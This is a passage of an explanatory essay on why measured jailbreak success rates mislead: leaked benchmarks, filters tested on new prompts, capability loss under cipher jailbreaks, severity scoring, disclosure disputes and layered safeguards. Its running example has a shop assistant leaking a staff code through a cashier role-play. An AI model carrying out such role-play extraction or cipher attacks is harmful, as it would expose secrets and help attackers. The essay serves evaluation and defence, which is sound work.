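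This can happen without anyone intending to cheat, because public text ends up in training data. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, found models that could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers before they had been trained as assistants. Giving no credit for the leaked questions substantially lowered some models' scores and changed their ranking. In a jailbreak test, exposure to the prompts alone might not change the measured rate much. The rate would fall mainly if training also taught the model to refuse them.

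*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten filter models on public prompts and on 145 newly written ones. All ten did worse on the new prompts. The best filter overall classified 91.0 percent of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8 percent of the new ones. The filters may have been trained on the public prompts, but the new prompts may also have been harder, because many presented harmful requests as business or research tasks. Another filter's accuracy fell by only 6.5 percentage points, which is some evidence that difficulty does not explain the whole drop.

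Public prompts can also be too easy for models to refuse. *Intent Laundering* (2026) reports that good safety results on two widely used collections depend largely on openly alarming words in the requests. Bayoumi and colleagues tested their undefended models on the public sets AdvBench and JailbreakBench and found attack success rates of 0.7 and 2.2 percent, too low for any defense to show an improvement. The same models failed on 34.0 and 21.7 percent of the HarmBench requests.

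Replaying attacks that beat one system is a poor way to measure the risk to another. Bayoumi and colleagues took attacks that had beaten a defended Qwen and sent each one once to Llama behind the same defense. Only 7 percent worked. An attacker targeting Llama directly succeeded more often against every defense tested.

Keeping the prompts secret is one remedy. Maple and colleagues do not publish the attacks in the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, partly to stop developers from fitting their models to it, but they let authorized auditors and trusted researchers examine the evidence. The related MLCommons safety benchmark has a public practice set and a private official one. Secrecy makes it harder for readers without access to judge what the rate covers, so the selection rules should still be public.

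If a test distribution is written as a rule rather than a list of prompts, the tester can draw new prompts from it. If the old prompts now fail to jailbreak the model much more often than new ones do, the model has probably learned the old ones. If both fail equally often, the repair works across the distribution.

The assistant may also have learned to refuse requests because of the jailbreak's form, as some of the larger models in the MLCommons tests may have. The shop can check by putting a harmless question, such as when the store opens, inside the cashier story. If the assistant refuses that too, it is reacting to the story, and an attacker who asks for the code in another way may still get it.

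### How useful the reply is

A successful jailbreak does not always give the attacker anything useful. The staff code is a simple case because the reply either contains the real code or does not. When a request needs expert knowledge, however, the model might comply but give a wrong or incomplete answer. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* compares 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys, 20 of which judged attacks by success rate alone.

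In May 2026, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* measured how much ability models lose when a jailbreak surrounds the question. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, applied 28 jailbreaks to harmless multiple-choice questions from five biology benchmarks, using five Claude models. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result. They calculated

relative loss = (normal accuracy − accuracy with jailbreak) / normal accuracy.

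The average loss was 33.1 percent (20.4 percentage points of accuracy) for Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, and 7.7 percent (7.1 points) for Claude Opus 4.6 at its maximum reasoning setting. More capable models were better at decoding ciphers, which most of the jailbreaks used.

The jailbreaks reduced performance more on tasks that required more reasoning. Averaged over all the models, performance fell 21.8 percent on the benchmark that needed the most reasoning and 12.0 percent on the one that needed the least. In a preliminary test on a longer task that the model carried out as an agent, some of the jailbreaks cut performance by an average of 40 percent.

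The average also hides large differences between attacks. Some complex ciphers got past Anthropic's filter in 52 to 92 percent of attempts but reduced the model's ability by about a third. The strongest attack got past it in at least 92 percent of attempts and reduced Opus 4.6's ability by only 2 percent. A tester needs to measure each attack's success rate together with the ability the model retains, because multiplying averages from different attacks could hide the most dangerous one.

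The study covers only one company's models, and it assumes that losses on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones. Choosing the best of ten ways of asking may also make the losses look slightly too small. Even so, the results are a good reason not to assume that a strong model's jailbroken replies will be too poor to use.

### How severe a success is

Even a correct and useful reply may add little to what an attacker could already do. The draft severity scale from Anthropic scores cyberattack jailbreaks on four points:

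- how far the output takes attackers beyond their existing tools;
- how many different tasks the technique works on;
- how easily someone who knows the technique can turn it into an attack;
- how easily an attacker could find the technique.

The total gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The success rate alone isn't enough to determine the level, because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new gets level 0 whatever its other scores, and one very dangerous output can raise the level even if the technique rarely works.

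The severity of a jailbreak can change while the model stays the same. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. This would have been a severe result in December 2021, before other tools could detect the flaw, but it would score 0 today because every security scanner can find it.

The Amazon report on Fable 5 led to a dispute of this kind. On June 12, 2026, after learning of the report, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for more than two weeks. Anthropic then found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. The report also included one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested, including Haiku 4.5, could produce it. By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak was real but gave an attacker almost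 nothing beyond what weaker models already offered.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, by Adam Gleave and co-authors, objects that AI companies contest the severity of jailbreaks that outsiders report, set their own timetables for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act. Someone other than the developer should be able to check a low severity score, ideally by giving the same task to weaker models.

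Severity also depends on who bears the loss. Anthropic excludes jailbreaks that reveal Claude's system prompt from its cyberattack scale, and it publishes those prompts itself. The same kind of jailbreak costs the shop money because its system prompt contains the staff code.

### Safeguards outside the model

A test of the model alone usually overstates the risk if other safeguards would stop the attempt or limit its effects. OpenAI describes combining model refusals with automatic filters, later detection of misuse and action against attackers. The shop might limit how many messages a customer can send, or its checkout might accept the code only from staff accounts.

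An account ban mainly limits the number of tries. If the shop bans customers after three failed role-plays, an attacker who would otherwise try ten has a 23 percent chance of success instead of 57. The ban achieves little if the attacker can open another account in a minute. It also comes too late if the third role-play gets the attacker the code.

The tester's account can affect the measured success rate. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to behave differently with users flagged as potentially high risk. An account that has sent a thousand jailbreaks may be flagged, and a test from it could understate the success rate for a new attacker. A test from an account with special permissions could overstate it. The tester should use ordinary accounts and record any warnings or restrictions.

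### One leak or many

Some harms add up across failures. If each leak gave away a different single-use code worth $20, the shop's expected loss would be $20 times the expected number of leaks, and halving the leak rate would halve the loss. With one reusable code, the first leak could cause nearly all the damage, so the shop needs to know the chance of at least one leak rather than the average number of leaks.

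The table shows both for 20 independent staff-training attempts in a month, before and after the shop blocks the cashier prompt.

| Situation | Leak rate per attempt | Expected leaks | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the block | 44% | 8.8 | Over 99.9% |
| After it, copiers reword the prompt | 27% | 5.4 | 99.8% |
| After it, copiers write their own role-plays | 8.2% | 1.6 | 82% |
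| After it, copiers send the same text | 2.5% | 0.5 | 39% |

In the most hopeful case, the loss falls by about 94 percent if the codes are single-use, but the shop still has a 39 percent chance of losing a reusable code that month. For that chance to fall to 5 percent, the assistant could leak in at most about 0.26 percent of attempts. By the rule of three, the tester would need nearly 1,200 independent role-plays without a leak to support that rate. Replacing the reusable code with single-use ones would be easier, and the total harm would then grow with the number of leaks.

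Slightly lowering the success rate for abusive messages reduces how many are produced. But if a single correct answer could let someone cause a disaster, and many people can keep trying, a low average rate is not very reassuring.

### Directions and checks

The table also includes selection on success, weighting and judge error, which can distort the rate before these later problems arise. "Too low" means the measured rate understates the risk.

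| Cause | Direction | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers adapt or keep trying | Too low | Run an adaptive test with a stated effort budget |
| The shop blocks a known prompt | Old rate too high; retest with the old text too low | Draw new rewordings and read the logs again |
| Developers train on the test prompts | Too low | Compare old prompts with new draws from the same rule |
| The model refuses the jailbreak's form | Too low for other forms of attack | Put a harmless question in the same jailbreak |
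| Jailbroken replies are wrong or incomplete | Too high | Compare accuracy with and without the jailbreak |
| Attackers can get the same help elsewhere | Too high | Give the task to weaker models and public tools |
| Other safeguards stop the attempt | Too high if the test leaves them out | Test the whole system from ordinary accounts |
| One success does most of the damage | Too low if readers look only at the average | Calculate the chance of at least one success |
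| The tester keeps only prompts that worked | Too high | Keep the failures, or retest on new draws |
| Test weights differ from real use | Either | Estimate the shares from logs |
| The judge makes mistakes | Either; often too high when failures are rare | Label a random sample of replies by hand |
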